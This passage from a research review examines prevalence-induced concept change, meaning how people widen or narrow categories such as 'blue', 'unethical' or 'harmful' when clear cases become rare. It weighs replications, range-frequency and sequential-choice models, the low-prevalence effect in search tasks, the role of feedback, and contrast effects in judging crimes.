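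This could reasonably explain an uncertain result, but I doubt it explains the whole difference. The two intervals don't overlap, and a study that was merely too small would normally have an interval wide enough to include the earlier estimate. Both intervals may be too narrow, because the statistical model lets participants differ in their overall readiness to say "overweight" and in how that changes over time, but not in how strongly they respond to size. Clearer Thinking also points out that a few answers about very heavy bodies can distort the fitted curves. If that happened, the coefficient is a poor guide to how participants judged average bodies in either study.

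The raw answers from the last 200 trials are more informative. We added up Clearer Thinking's counts for the five ambiguous images. Women in the original study called these images overweight 43% of the time when heavier bodies had become rare and 35% of the time when the mix was stable. In the replication, the figures were 42% and 37%, a gap of 5 points in the same direction as the original's 8. These figures compare groups at the end of the session, so they don't establish that anyone changed her mind. The replication's 42% is also based on only 204 judgments.

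Women's judgments of the images just below the dividing line are weak evidence against the effect. Women saw these images often, so there is plenty of data. In the original study, women in the changing group called the four images nearest the line overweight slightly more often than women in the stable group did (3.7% against 2.2%). In the replication, they did so slightly less often (1.7% against 2.3%). However, we wouldn't expect much of a shift when the percentages are this close to zero.

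If the replication failed because it had too few ambiguous images, the original study is also weaker evidence, since it used the same images. Clearer Thinking recommends raising the dividing line to a BMI of about 32 and adding more images in the ambiguous range. Until someone does that, we won't know whether the effect occurs when people judge women's bodies.

### Men's bodies and other categories

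Devine, Germain and colleagues (2025) tested young men's judgments of body size in *Changes in the prevalence of muscular, but not thin, bodies*. The men's judgments shifted when the prevalence of muscular bodies changed, but not when the prevalence of thin bodies did.

Albrecht and Spektor (2025), in *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change*, cite this work as a case where the effect is absent for male bodies, which is too simple given the result for muscular ones. They also suspect, plausibly, that the effect may depend both on how often people see members of a category and on what they have already learned about it, such as which bodies their society admires. The pattern fits, since muscularity is a common ideal for men and thinness is more often one for women. But the trouble with the women's images is a reminder that a null result can come from the choice of stimuli.

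Albrecht and Spektor also write that nobody has systematically tested what happens when a socially undesirable category becomes rarer. This seems wrong, or at least overstated, because Levari and colleagues made threatening faces and unethical proposals rarer, and both are undesirable. However, no one seems to have varied desirability while keeping everything else the same. Knowing whether desirability changes the effect would be useful for an exclusion rule, because the rule concerns conduct that people want to eliminate.

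The same review mentions studies of emotion by Plate and colleagues. Adults and children first learned a boundary between emotions from feedback. When the experimenters withdrew the feedback and changed how common the emotions were, both groups shifted the boundary substantially. This supports the general idea because people moved the boundary even after learning a consistent one.

In *Confidence in Prevalence-Induced Concept Change* (Ammalainen and Eppinger, 2026), 81 people sorted invented characters into two kinds, Boubas and Kikis, and rated how confident they were. The study was preregistered, meaning that the researchers recorded their plan before collecting data. For one group, the share of Boubas dropped from 50% to 10% a quarter of the way through. People who had been more confident before the drop were less likely to call a Kiki a Bouba after it. The abstract doesn't give the size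 of the basic effect. It presents confidence as a possible cause of resistance to the effect, but the researchers did not manipulate confidence, and confident people may have been better at telling the characters apart.

*Prevalence Induced Concept Change In Gender Perceptions* describes an experiment in which 300 people rated faces or objects as masculine or feminine. Some saw only masculine items, some only feminine ones, and others both. Participants who saw only one kind rated the items as less stereotypical than participants who saw both did. In a separate task, people who had seen only masculine items also rated neutral behaviours as warmer and less dominant. These results fit the idea that people judge things against their surroundings. But the experiment compared groups who saw different mixes, and did not track how one person's judgments changed as a category became rare.

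### How secure is the effect in each domain?

| Domain | Source | Sample | Design | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | Devine and colleagues | 60 younger and 60 older adults | Direct replication | Effect in both groups, smaller in older adults |
| Colour | Mühlbauer | Unstated | Two new experiments on blue | Effect in both experiments |
| Colour | Student's attempt, on FORRT | Online, number unstated | Replication of Study 1 | Failure, no figures |
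| Research proposals | Devine and colleagues | Same 120 people | Direct replication | Younger: 1.19, p < .0001; older: 0.21, p = .13 |
| Mental illness | Speerforck and colleagues | 138 students | Extension | Condition by trial: 0.51, p = .02 |
| Women's bodies | Original study of 2022, in Clearer Thinking | 419 women | Extension | 3.85 (3.10 to 4.61) |
| Women's bodies | Clearer Thinking | 201 women | Direct replication of the 2022 study | 0.53 (−0.38 to 1.43) |
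| Men's bodies | Devine and colleagues (2025) | Young men, number unstated | Extension | Effect for muscular bodies, none for thin ones |
| Invented characters | Ammalainen and Eppinger | 81 people | Extension | Fewer false alarms among confident people; basic effect unstated |
| Gender | *Prevalence Induced Concept Change In Gender Perceptions* | 300 people | Comparison of groups with different mixes | Less stereotypical ratings after one-sided mixes |

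The colour effect has the strongest support. Levari and colleagues found it in five experiments, and two other teams have found it since. One failed online replication, reported without details, shouldn't change our minds much, though a large, well-documented failure would.

The effect is probably real for young adults judging research proposals. The evidence comes from 84 students at Harvard and 60 younger adults in Montreal. The two studies share a co-author and, more importantly, the same set of proposals. If something peculiar about those proposals made people stricter towards the end, it would have affected both studies. The mental-illness experiment makes that explanation less likely, since it used different items on a similar schedule, but its result was only just significant. The effect on ethical judgments may be small or absent in people over 60.

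The evidence for threatening faces is weaker. The result comes from 48 students, and there seems to be no published replication. There also seem to be no published experiments in which racist remarks or hateful posts become rare, although prejudice was one of Haslam's original examples of concept creep. For now, the claim that people widen those categories because clear cases have become scarce is based on analogy with judgments of dots, research proposals and descriptions of mental illness.

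## Why does the threshold move?

When serious cases become rare, a judge may start to compare each case with milder ones than before. Levari and colleagues suggested in 2018 that the brain evaluates most things by comparing them with other relevant things. That leaves open which things are relevant, which might be the cases the judge has seen in the past hour, all the cases she remembers, or only the last two or three. A break or a change of docket could restore her threshold if it depends on the last few cases, but it could stay low for decades if it depends on everything she has seen in her career.

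### Range-frequency theory

The psychologist Allen Parducci proposed range-frequency theory in 1965. It holds that people judge an item partly by where it lies between the extremes and partly by how many other items lie below it. Parducci, in *Contextual Skewing and Overall Mean Judgment*, writes the judgment J as a weighted average:

J = wR + (1 − w)F

R is the item's position in the range, from 0 for the lowest item to 1 for the highest. F is the share of items below it. The weight w is between 0 and 1, and a higher w means the extremes matter more and rank matters less.

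Suppose exam marks run from 20 to 100 and a student gets 60. She is halfway up the range, so R is 0.5. If 80% of the class did worse, F is 0.8, and with w = 0.5, J is 0.65. In a stronger class with the same top and bottom marks, where only 30% did worse, J for the same mark is 0.4.

Parducci tested the idea with small sums of money. Participants turned over cards to win an amount and rated how satisfying it was from 1 to 7. One group's amounts ran from 1 to 21 cents and were mostly near the top of the range, while the other's ran from 7 to 27 cents and were mostly near the bottom. Both groups won 14 cents on average, but the first group's mean rating was 4.5 and the second's was 3.4. With w = 0.5, the theory predicts 4.5 and 3.5.

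His data on single items are closer to our subject. He compiled ten comparisons from published experiments on things like the size of squares, the number of dots in a display and the sweetness of drinks. In all ten, people rated an item near the middle of the scale higher when most of the other items were low. The difference ranged from 11% to 42% of the full scale. By the same logic, a middling research proposal should seem worse when most of the others are harmless.

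The rank term F is essential here because in the 2018 experiments the extremes stayed the same and only the mix changed. Not everyone accepts that rank matters in every kind of judgment. *Contextual effects in salary satisfaction* discusses a 2021 study of pay by Putnam-Farr and Morewedge that did not find the expected effect of rank, but argues that the study was not designed as a powerful test of rank and that there is strong evidence for rank effects in related kinds of judgment.

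### An illustration with harm

In this invented example, a board rates the severity of conduct from 0 to 10. Its members give range and rank equal weight (w = 0.5) and count a case as harmful when J reaches 0.5. The cases are spread evenly within each half of the scale.

At first, half the cases are above 5. A case at 5 is halfway up the range and has half the cases below it, so R, F and J are all 0.5 and the threshold is 5.

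Then serious cases become rare, and only 6% are above 5. The other 94% lie between 0 and 5, so for a case at severity s in that region, F = 0.94 × s/5 = 0.188s. R is still s/10. So

J = 0.5 × 0.1s + 0.5 × 0.188s = 0.144s,

which reaches 0.5 when s is about 3.5. A case at 4 used to get a J of 0.4, and the board let it pass. It now gets 0.58, and the board counts it as harmful.

Finally, suppose the rare serious cases become much worse, so that the scale runs to 20 while 6% of cases are still above 5. R is now s/20, J is 0.119s, and the threshold rises to about 4.2.

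| Cases the board sees | Threshold | Share it counts as harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Half above 5, worst possible 10 | 5.0 | 50% |
| 6% above 5, worst possible 10 | 3.5 | 35% |
| 6% above 5, worst possible 20 | 4.2 | 21% |

In the second row, the share of cases above 5 has fallen by 88%, but the share the board counts as harmful has fallen by only 30%. The members still condemn every case with a J of 0.5 or more, so they might reasonably think they have been consistent. But J measures a case's standing among other cases, and that standing has changed.

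The size of the shift depends on w. If the members cared only about range (w = 1), the threshold would stay at 5 in the second row. If they cared only about rank (w = 0), it would fall to 2.7, and they would always condemn the worse half of whatever they saw. The result for w = 0.5 is roughly in line with the colour data. By the end of the Montreal dot task, younger adults usually called a dot "blue" when it was a third of the way from purple to blue, so their threshold had probably fallen below 3.3 on a ten-point scale.

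The illustration also assumes that the board decides cases by comparing J with a fixed cut-off. Parducci's participants gave ratings and did not have to permit or forbid anything. A board that defined "harmful" as "causes lasting injury", and checked each case against that definition, would rely less on J, so the theory would predict little shift.

### Stretching the range

The third row of the table suggests a way to test the theory. If people judge ambiguous cases partly by their position in the range, making the rare cases more extreme should move the ambiguous ones back down that range. Levari tried this in *Range-frequency effects can explain and eliminate prevalence-induced concept change* (*Cognition*, 2022). According to Albrecht and Spektor, he extended the range of the category that was becoming rarer so that ambiguous items kept the same relative position, and this reduced or removed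 the effect.

This is good evidence for the theory because it is hard to see why tiredness, or trying to give each answer equally often, would produce the result. But Albrecht and Spektor's account gives no sample sizes or estimates, and it matters whether the effect was reduced or removed. In the illustration, doubling the worst possible severity undoes only about half the shift. To bring the threshold back to 5, the scale would have to run to about 83, or to about 13 if w = 0.8. So if a modest extension removed the effect completely, people must have given range considerably more weight than rank.

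*Exposure to descriptions of traumatic events narrows one's concept of trauma* (2023), which Brown University lists among Levari's publications, reports an effect in the direction range-frequency theory predicts. Reading about severe events adds cases at the top of the scale, which should make milder ones seem less traumatic. But this result doesn't isolate the effect of range, because adding severe cases also lowers the rank of the milder ones.

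The theory is the same whatever people are judging. It doesn't explain why young men's judgments shifted with the prevalence of muscular bodies but not of thin ones, unless men weigh range and rank differently for the two or bring different comparisons from outside the laboratory.

### The influence of the last few cases

Robert Wilson offered a different explanation in a 2018 preprint, *Sequential choice effects predict prevalence-induced concept change*. On his account, each answer depends partly on the last few items and the person's own last few answers, even when the mix is constant. The threshold can therefore move without people having any sense of the overall mix.

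Devine and colleagues reproduce his model. For the dot task, it amounts to

log(p / (1 − p)) = a + bx − cX + dY

Here p is the probability of answering "blue", a is the person's general readiness to say "blue", and x is how blue the current dot is. X is a running total of how blue the earlier dots were, and Y is a running total of her earlier answers. Both totals give less weight to older dots and answers. The minus sign before c means a run of purple dots makes her more likely to call the next dot blue. The plus sign before d means she tends to repeat her earlier answers.

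To see how this could produce concept change, suppose blueness runs from −1 to 1 and each step back in the series halves a dot's weight. When half the dots are blue, X averages zero, so past dots have no net influence over the session. When only 6% are blue, the average dot is at −0.44 and X averages −0.88. If c is 1, this adds 0.88 to the log-odds of "blue", which raises a 50% chance that she calls a dot blue to 71%.

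A participant's tendency to repeat her recent answers works against the pull toward calling more dots blue, because most of those answers were "not blue". The size of the shift depends on the relative strength of these two influences. Repetition could therefore have steadied the older adults' judgments in the Montreal dot task.

Wilson's main evidence is that he could predict the size of the shift from how people behaved while the mix was constant. He reported that this worked for colours, faces and research proposals. If he is right, the threshold moves because small biases that are always present stop cancelling out when clear cases become rare.

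Other experiments suggest that people rely heavily on recent items. Stewart and Brown (2004), in *Sequence Effects in the Categorization of Tones Varying in Frequency*, asked people to sort ten tones into two categories. The tones played one and two trials earlier had a significant effect on the answer to the current one. They argue that people may have no lasting memory of how high a tone was and may have to judge it by its difference from the last few. This explanation is more plausible for tones, or for 100 shades between purple and blue, than for a proposal to lie to volunteers about a plant, because a reviewer can remember that a proposal involved a lie without comparing it with anything.

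### Can the two accounts be told apart?

The two explanations overlap. If someone judges each dot by its rank among the last ten, their judgments will also seem, from one trial to the next, to be pushed away from recent dots. Wilson's success in predicting the shift therefore doesn't rule out range-frequency theory, if the range and ranks come from a short stretch of recent items.

Mühlbauer compared range-frequency theory with criterion-setting theory, which Treisman and Williams published in 1984 and which is closely related to Wilson's model. In criterion-setting theory, a judge adjusts her threshold after every trial in light of recent items and answers. Mühlbauer found that either theory could predict both the size of the shift in her colour experiments and how it developed over time, so a good fit to data of this kind is not enough to choose between them.

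Levari's experiment is more useful for this purpose. In the invented example, the average severity of the cases is 5 at first and 2.8 after serious cases become rare. If the scale is then stretched to 20, the average rises only to 3.1, because so few cases are in the stretched part. A judge whose threshold followed the average of past cases would undo about a seventh of the shift, compared with about half under range-frequency theory. If she remembered only the last few cases, an extreme one would affect only the few judgments that followed it. So if stretching the range did remove the effect, Wilson's model would probably need an extra term for range.

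A third possibility is that people loosen their standard because they think they are missing something. Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, proposes this for a task in which 98 people looked for a letter T among Ls and never learned whether they were right. When Ts were rare, people more often reported one that wasn't there. This is hard to explain with range-frequency theory, since a T is not an extreme kind of L and there is no obvious scale on which to rank the displays.

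However, Cox did not measure what people believed about the number of Ts. In the 2018 dot task, people who knew that blue dots would become less common still shifted their threshold. Perhaps a fear of missing cases adds to the effect in visual search but isn't needed to produce it when people judge one dot at a time. This fear could matter more for officials, who may suspect that a fall in serious cases means offenders have learned to hide.

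### How long would the shift last?

Wilson's account predicts that the shift lasts as long as clear cases stay rare and disappears soon after they return. How soon depends on how quickly past items lose their influence. In the Montreal dot task, the average decay rate for younger adults' past answers was 0.45. If each step back multiplies an answer's weight by that rate, an answer from five judgments ago has about 4% of the weight of the latest one. The influence of past dots may fade more slowly or more quickly, but if it fades at a similar rate, people should recover their old threshold within about ten judgments of the old mix returning.

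It is less clear what happens when judgments are far apart. Wilson's model includes the number of judgments but not the time between them, and people presumably forget with time as well. Devine and colleagues point out that decisions outside the laboratory are often hours, days or months apart, and that researchers need to check whether the effect persists across such gaps. If it doesn't, it may influence a content moderator who makes hundreds of decisions a day but not a court that hears one serious case a week.

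Range-frequency theory makes no definite prediction about duration, because it doesn't specify how long an item stays in the comparison. Parducci says that in the simplest experiments the comparison set is just what participants saw in the session. Even that is hard to confirm from the 2018 design. Suppose the board in the illustration sees 200 cases, half of them serious, and then 600 more, of which 6% are serious. If its members compare each case with all 800, about 17% of the comparison set is serious and the threshold ends up at 3.8. If they compare it only with the recent cases, the threshold ends up at 3.5. Only a very precise experiment could detect the difference.

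The threshold moves less if people also draw on cases they saw before the session. Suppose the members had already seen 10,000 cases, half of them serious, and gave every case equal weight. After the same session, their threshold would have fallen only to 4.9. Participants in the experiments shifted much further within an hour or so, so they were probably relying mostly on what they had just seen. But few of them can have reviewed research proposals before. An experienced war-crimes prosecutor's threshold might move much less, and a recruit who had seen only mild cases might start with a low threshold and keep it.

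Albrecht and Spektor conclude that it is still unclear whether the shift permanently restructures a category or depends on the items people have just seen. They note that the same uncertainty affects decision by sampling, a related theory in which people judge an item by comparing it with others they draw from memory.

Some evidence suggests that the effects of prevalence can outlast the cases that caused them. *How one block of trials influences the next*, a large online study of decisions about images of skin lesions, reports that the prevalence of disease in one set of images had persistent effects on decisions about the next. These effects lasted longer than a momentary contrast with the previous image, but far less than decades.

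A more direct test would restore the original mix at the end of a session and count how many judgments people need to recover their original threshold. Researchers could also retest participants a week later.

### A neural network with the opposite bias

Many standard models of categorisation predict that people will be *less* likely to put ambiguous items into a category when it is rare. Suppose 94% of dots are purple and you can't tell a particular dot's colour. Guessing purple gives you the best chance of being right. Albrecht and Spektor note that models that minimise errors generally behave this way, so a model of prevalence-induced concept change needs to include something besides minimising errors.

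The researchers tested whether a memory for recent items would be enough to move the threshold. They trained a small recurrent neural network, a program that carries information forward from earlier items in a series, to sort numbers between 0 and 1 into a lower and an upper category. The first 500 numbers came evenly from the whole scale, and 90% of the next 500 came from the lower half. The researchers labeled every item with its category during training, then tested the network without feedback on a set in which the upper category was rare.

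The network's *recall*, the share of a category's true members that it identified, was 1.00 for the more common category but only 0.61 for the rarer one. When it assigned an item to the rarer category, it was right 99% of the time. A network with the human bias would have found nearly all the rare items and wrongly included many others. Albrecht and Spektor varied the network's size, memory length and training, and got similar results each time.

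The recall of 0.61 may mean that the network kept its threshold at 0.5, rather than developing an opposite bias. The training labels were partly random near the midpoint, so a number such as 0.45 had a 27% chance of being labelled as upper category. Albrecht and Spektor write that they scored the network by whether each number was above or below 0.5. That should put about 100 of the 999 test items in the upper category, but their results list 161. Labels drawn as in training would put about 155 there, including about 62 for numbers below the midpoint. A network with its threshold at exactly 0.5 would miss those 62 and have a recall of about 0.60.

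Either way, the experiment is a weak test of an explanation of human behaviour, because the training labels made context irrelevant. The chance that a number was labelled as belonging to the upper category depended only on the number itself, so a network that learned this well would ignore the earlier items and not show concept change. The people in the 2018 experiments had no such labels to learn from.

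Albrecht and Spektor anticipate this objection, noting that they too withheld feedback during the test and that people also arrive with categories already learned. This is a fair point about "blue", which children learn partly from correction, but it is less convincing for "unethical", because no child is reliably told whether each borderline act is unethical. They also acknowledge that a more complex network, or different training, might produce the human pattern.

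Their result counts against the idea that any system with a memory for recent items will widen a category when its members become rare. Range-frequency theory and Wilson's model both avoid this problem by adding a comparison with past items that affects the answer whether or not it improves accuracy. People who receive reliable corrections may learn to discount that comparison, as the network presumably did.

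## When does rarity make people miss harms instead?

The *low-prevalence effect* is the tendency to miss or reject a larger share of true instances when they are rare. It tends to affect airport screeners and radiologists, who look for things that are nearly always absent. In a 2007 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searched simulated X-ray images of luggage for guns and knives. They missed 20% of the weapons when half the bags contained one, and 46% when only 2% did.

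Professionals also miss rare harms. *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013) compared how clinicians read breast-cancer images in a laboratory, where half the cases had cancer, and in what they took to be their ordinary work, where 1% did. Clinicians missed cancers at work that they found in the laboratory. The two settings differed in more than prevalence, but we would expect clinicians to take more care with apparently real patients. Detection is even worse when targets are extremely rare. *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect* (Mitroff and Biggs, 2013) analysed millions of trials from a smartphone baggage-screening game and found that players were very bad at detecting the rarest items.

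Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people needed about 1.8 standard deviations more evidence (95% interval 1.46 to 2.14) before they would say one was present. Their ability to tell targets from other items did not reliably change. The direction of the effect is much less doubtful than its size, which may be too high because the shifts were larger in smaller studies, a pattern that can appear when researchers leave weak results unpublished.

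### A stricter threshold or a shorter search

A screener can miss a gun because she looks at it and takes it for a hairdryer, or because she stops looking before she reaches it. Wolfe and Van Wert (2010), in *Varying target prevalence reveals two, dissociable decision criteria in visual search*, argue that prevalence affects both kinds of miss. One threshold determines whether she judges each item she attends to as a target, and another determines how long she searches before answering that nothing is there. In their experiment, people's readiness to say "yes" and the time they took to say "no" both varied with prevalence, but the time they took to report a target did not. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that people look at fewer objects in each image as targets become rarer, which supports the idea of a shorter search.

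When weapons are rare, a screener can miss more of them both because she stops searching sooner and because she becomes stricter about what she counts as a weapon. In an invented example, when weapons are common, she looks at 95% of them and recognises 84% of those, so she misses 20% overall. When weapons are rare, she looks at 75% and recognises 72% of those, so she misses 46%. She would have missed 37% if she had only stopped sooner, and 32% if she had only become stricter.

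Some misses happen simply because people answer too quickly. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, found that people who pressed "no" often knew a target was present, and they caught the mistake when they could correct their last answer. Haste doesn't explain every miss, because people still miss rare weapons in realistic baggage images even when they can correct their answers.

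A shorter search reduces detection, whereas a stricter decision about each item is a change in threshold, and only the second is the reverse of prevalence-induced concept change. It can also be quite rational. Someone who wants to minimise the expected cost of her mistakes should say "yes" when

L > ((1 − p) / p) × (F / M)

Here L is how many times more likely the evidence is with a weapon present than without one, p is the prevalence of weapons, F is how bad a false alarm is, and M is how bad a miss is. If both mistakes are equally bad, L must exceed 1 when half the bags contain a weapon, but 49 when only 2% do. If missing a weapon is 49 times as bad as opening a harmless bag, L need only exceed 1 when 2% of bags contain a weapon.

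This reasoning applies when the judge is unsure of the facts. The ethics reviewer who read about the itching plant knew what the researchers planned to do, so the rarity of unethical proposals gave her no evidence about whether that plan was acceptable.

### Feedback reverses the shift

Participants in the 2018 experiments never learned whether their answers were right, but in many search experiments people learn this after every trial. *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions* (Lyu, Levari and colleagues, 2021) tested whether this difference could explain the opposite results.

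In Experiment 1, the researchers recruited 60 people online and analysed the answers of 51. Each person judged 600 dots with feedback and 600 without, and they varied which condition came first. In both conditions, half of the first 200 dots came from the blue half of the range. The researchers then abruptly cut the share to 10% for the other 400, without telling participants. The feedback treated "blue" as the right answer for any dot in the blue half.

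When blue dots became rare, people with feedback called fewer dots blue across the whole colour range, while people without feedback called more dots blue. Their ability to distinguish the two halves of the range hardly changed in either condition, so feedback had reversed the direction in which the threshold for calling a dot blue moved. Lyu and colleagues found the usual effect without feedback in people recruited online, which makes the failed online replication of the dot task less worrying, although Levari was again one of the authors.

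Experiment 2 used shapes instead of colours. Forty-eight people read descriptions of a rounded "Bouba" and a bumpy "Kiki", saw examples, and then judged whether each shape was a Bouba. The share of Boubas fell from 50% to 10%. With feedback, people became less willing to call a shape a Bouba, whichever condition came first. Without feedback, they became more willing if they did that condition first, but not if they had already done the task with feedback.

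Earlier feedback did not protect people in the same way when they judged colours. People who had received it were stricter about "blue" afterwards, but they still relaxed their standard when blue dots became rare. Perhaps people rely more on feedback for a category they have only just learned than for one they have known since childhood. If so, brief training might do little to keep people's idea of "cruel" from changing.

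Lyu and colleagues suggest that people watch different things with and without feedback. Suppose a participant misclassifies a tenth of the blue dots and a tenth of the others. Out of 100 dots, half of them blue, she says "blue" 50 times, with five misses and five false alarms. When only ten are blue, she says "blue" 18 times. Without feedback, she can notice only that her "blue" answers have dropped from 50 to 18, so she may think she has become too strict and relax her standard. With feedback, she can see that nine of her ten mistakes are now false alarms, so she becomes stricter.

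This explanation is plausible, but the researchers did not measure what anyone was watching. It also fits poorly with Levari's experiment on extending the range, because someone who only counts her "blue" answers has no reason to care how extreme the rare cases are. People in the 2018 experiments also widened the category even after being warned that blue dots would become less common. Lyu and colleagues reply that people may not take enough account of such information.

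Cox extended the comparison to visual search by having people look for a T among Ls, with or without feedback. Both groups saw blocks where 80% or 20% of the displays contained a T. The 106 people with feedback missed more Ts in the 20% blocks and gave up sooner when there was no T. People without feedback reported more Ts that weren't there when real ones were rare, but showed no reliable change in how many Ts they missed or how soon they gave up. If they had only lowered their threshold for reporting a T, they should also have missed fewer, so their results match concept change imperfectly. Cox also ran the two conditions as separate experiments. He had no 50% block, so part of the difference between blocks may reflect how people behave when targets are unusually common.

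Caruso and colleagues review four further tasks in which researchers compared the two conditions, and Lyu and colleagues mention another with fingerprint examiners.

| Task | When targets become rare, with feedback | When targets become rare, without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Coloured dots | Stricter | More inclusive |
| Rounded and bumpy shapes | Stricter | More inclusive, unless feedback came first |
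| A T among Ls | More misses | More false alarms |
| Skin lesions | Stricter | Slightly more inclusive |
| Matching unfamiliar faces | More misses | No effect |
| Road hazards | Stricter | No reliable shift |
| Cancer cells in blood | Stricter | No reliable shift |
| Matching fingerprints | Stricter | No effect |

Feedback produced a stricter threshold or more misses in every task. Results without feedback varied much more, and in the more realistic tasks people widened the category slightly or not at all. Officials who get no feedback may therefore widen a category less than people judging dots do.

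Feedback isn't necessary for the low-prevalence effect either. Radiologists miss rare cancers even though they rarely find out at once whether they were right. Feedback can strengthen the effect, however. Across the search experiments that Caruso and colleagues combined, feedback after every trial made the shift larger by about one standard deviation, though the interval was wide (0.08 to 1.86). They think feedback works mainly by teaching people how rare targets are. Professional experience could do the same for radiologists, who know that few patients have cancer. If so, judges who knew that atrocities had almost disappeared might miss one even if nobody corrected them.

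### False headlines and phishing emails

Similar failures occur in tasks closer to ordinary life. In *Adaptive Intuitions Shape Susceptibility to Misinformation*, Orchinik and colleagues showed people news feeds in which most headlines were true or most were false. People made more mistakes, and faster ones, about whichever kind was rarer, so those who saw mainly true headlines were worse at spotting false ones. The researchers attribute this to a quick first guess based on what people have usually encountered. Orchinik's thesis, *Adaptive Intuitions in Complex Media Environments*, reports that these guesses carry over into new environments.

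*The news we use*, a review of the false headlines that psychologists use in experiments, also describes a study by Altay and colleagues with a seemingly different result. They varied the share of false headlines from 17% to 83% and found no change in people's ability to tell true headlines from false ones. The two findings may be compatible, because someone can become more willing to believe every headline without getting worse at telling true from false.

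In *Hacking The Human*, participants in a simulated office job handled 300 emails, of which 1%, 5% or 20% were attacks. An individual attack was significantly more likely to succeed at the 1% rate. The paper calls this a "prevalence paradox": as automatic filters remove more attacks, users become more likely to miss those that get through.

Officials in a society that had suppressed most atrocities might likewise dismiss early reports of a massacre because such reports had nearly always been false. They might also have started to count insults as serious harm. Both changes can happen together because the first affects how much evidence officials need that something happened, while the second affects how bad it must be to count.

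### Who could correct a verdict of "too harmful"?

Feedback could help stop an exclusion rule from widening only if someone knows the right answer. Security staff can find it by opening a bag, and a pathologist can find it by examining a tissue sample. An investigator can likewise find out whether a sect locks up its children. But she can't settle by further investigation whether that is harmful enough to deny the sect a share of the future, because people who agree on all the facts may still disagree about the threshold.

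Feedback can still make people's judgments consistent when there is no correct answer to discover. Lyu and colleagues set the boundary between blue and purple at an arbitrary midpoint, and participants who received feedback came to place it in similar spots. A society could train its judges to follow a convention in the same way, but it would have to decide whose convention to use.

The people who wrote the exclusion rule could leave behind a set of cases with verdicts. Lyu and colleagues suggest that, in medicine, supervisors could similarly slip cases with known diagnoses into a doctor's workload. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested this approach with letters. Scattering known targets among the trials, with feedback, reduced misses. But when people had to look for both Ts and Os, the benefit for each letter depended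 on how often it appeared among the known targets. Judges might therefore get little help from old verdicts about torture when they face a form of confinement that the rule's writers never imagined.

An appeal court could rule on new kinds of case. But its members would live in the same peaceful society as the judges below them, so their own threshold might have fallen. If it had, they would overturn the verdicts of any judge who had kept to the original standard. Asking the public would carry the same risk.

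False feedback can be worse than none because people tend to follow it. In a 2012 experiment that Caruso and colleagues describe, Schwark and colleagues told searchers that some of their correct "no" answers had been misses. The searchers then found more targets but also raised more false alarms. In *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota (2025) told participants in a simulated screening task that they had missed more cancers than they really had. This reversed the usual low prevalence effect, making participants too ready to report cancer.

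Honest feedback can mislead in a similar way if judges hear about only one kind of mistake. An ethics board that approves a dangerous study will probably hear about the injured volunteers, but if it rejects a harmless study, the study never runs and nobody learns that it was harmless. An exclusion rule has the same problem, because an excluded group can't show that it would have used the resources decently. Judges would then hear mostly about cases where they were too lenient, and might widen the rule in response.

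The opposite could happen if excluded groups were free to protest while the victims of admitted groups had no way to report their mistreatment. Judges would then hear mainly about wrongful exclusions and could become too slow to recognise real cruelty.

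## Do standards shift outside the laboratory when serious cases become rarer?

A convincing test outside the laboratory would need a setting where serious cases had become rarer and where the same people, or similar ones, had judged comparable mild cases before and after the decline. It would also have to rule out other reasons for a change in their judgments, such as better detection or a deliberate decision to be stricter. At the school in the earlier example, we could ask staff to judge the same written descriptions of incidents today and in ten years, and check whether anyone had rewritten the bullying policy in between.

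Hardly any research meets all these conditions, but a medical study reported by the American Child Health Association in 1934 comes fairly close. Doctors examined 389 children to decide who needed a tonsillectomy. Children cleared by one doctor went on to a second, and those cleared again went on to a third. Each doctor recommended the operation for about half the children they saw. At that rate, only about 50 of the 389 would have been cleared by all three. Leibovitch (2017) mentions the study in *Punishing on a Curve*, an article about criminal sentencing.

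The first round should have removed the clearest cases, yet the later doctors recommended surgery just as often, as we would expect if each doctor compared the children with one another. But no doctor judged children both before and after the clear cases had gone, so we can't tell whether any doctor's threshold changed. The doctors would also have recommended surgery for about half of any group if their opinions about tonsils were little better than coin tosses.

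### Crimes judged alongside other crimes

In *The Relativism of Absolute Judgments* (1968), Parducci gave each of two groups of students a different list of 18 acts and asked how wrong each act was. Six acts were on both lists. The other twelve were fairly mild on one list, such as cheating at solitaire, and much worse on the other, such as using guns on striking workers. He told the students to rate each act as if it were the only one. Leibovitch reports that students given the list of worse acts still rated the six shared acts more leniently.

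The lists differed in their extremes as well as their mix, so the result could come from range, rank or both. Parducci also compared two groups and did not follow anyone whose surroundings became milder.

Rodríguez and Blanco (2016), in *Contrast effect on the perception of the severity of a criminal offence*, found the same pattern in prison sentences. They gave 152 students at the University of the Basque Country five short descriptions of crimes and asked them to choose a sentence for each within the range set by Spanish law. The fifth was always the same violent robbery, with a range of 12 to 36 months. Half the students first sentenced four relatively severe offences, including negligent homicide, while the other half first sentenced four milder ones, including a road-safety offence. Students who had seen the severe offences were more likely to give the robber 12 or 16 months and less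 likely to give him 32 or 36 (p < .001 for the overall difference).

This design can distinguish contrast from *anchoring*, in which a number that someone has just considered pulls their next estimate towards it. The students in the severe group had just chosen longer sentences, so anchoring would have made them harsher on the robber, but they were more lenient.

Earlier studies of how people judge crimes had conflicting results. Pepitone and DiNubile reported a contrast effect in a 1976 laboratory experiment, which Srinivasan (2023), in *Judicial Scarring*, considers the closest match to his own research on real judges. Johnson (1977), in *Effect of the Severity of Crime, Attractiveness of the Defendant*, expected an assault to seem milder after a murder than after another assault. Each of 128 students judged an assault or a murder and then a second case, and Johnson found no contrast effect.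 But the students were spread over 16 conditions, so the study could easily have missed a modest effect.

Evans and Scott (1984), in *Effects of Item Order on the Perceived Seriousness of Crime*, moved several offences to different places in a questionnaire. People's ratings of an offence shifted towards the seriousness of the one before it, which is the opposite of a contrast effect. The order of the offences explained about as much of the variation in ratings as the respondents' demographic characteristics did.

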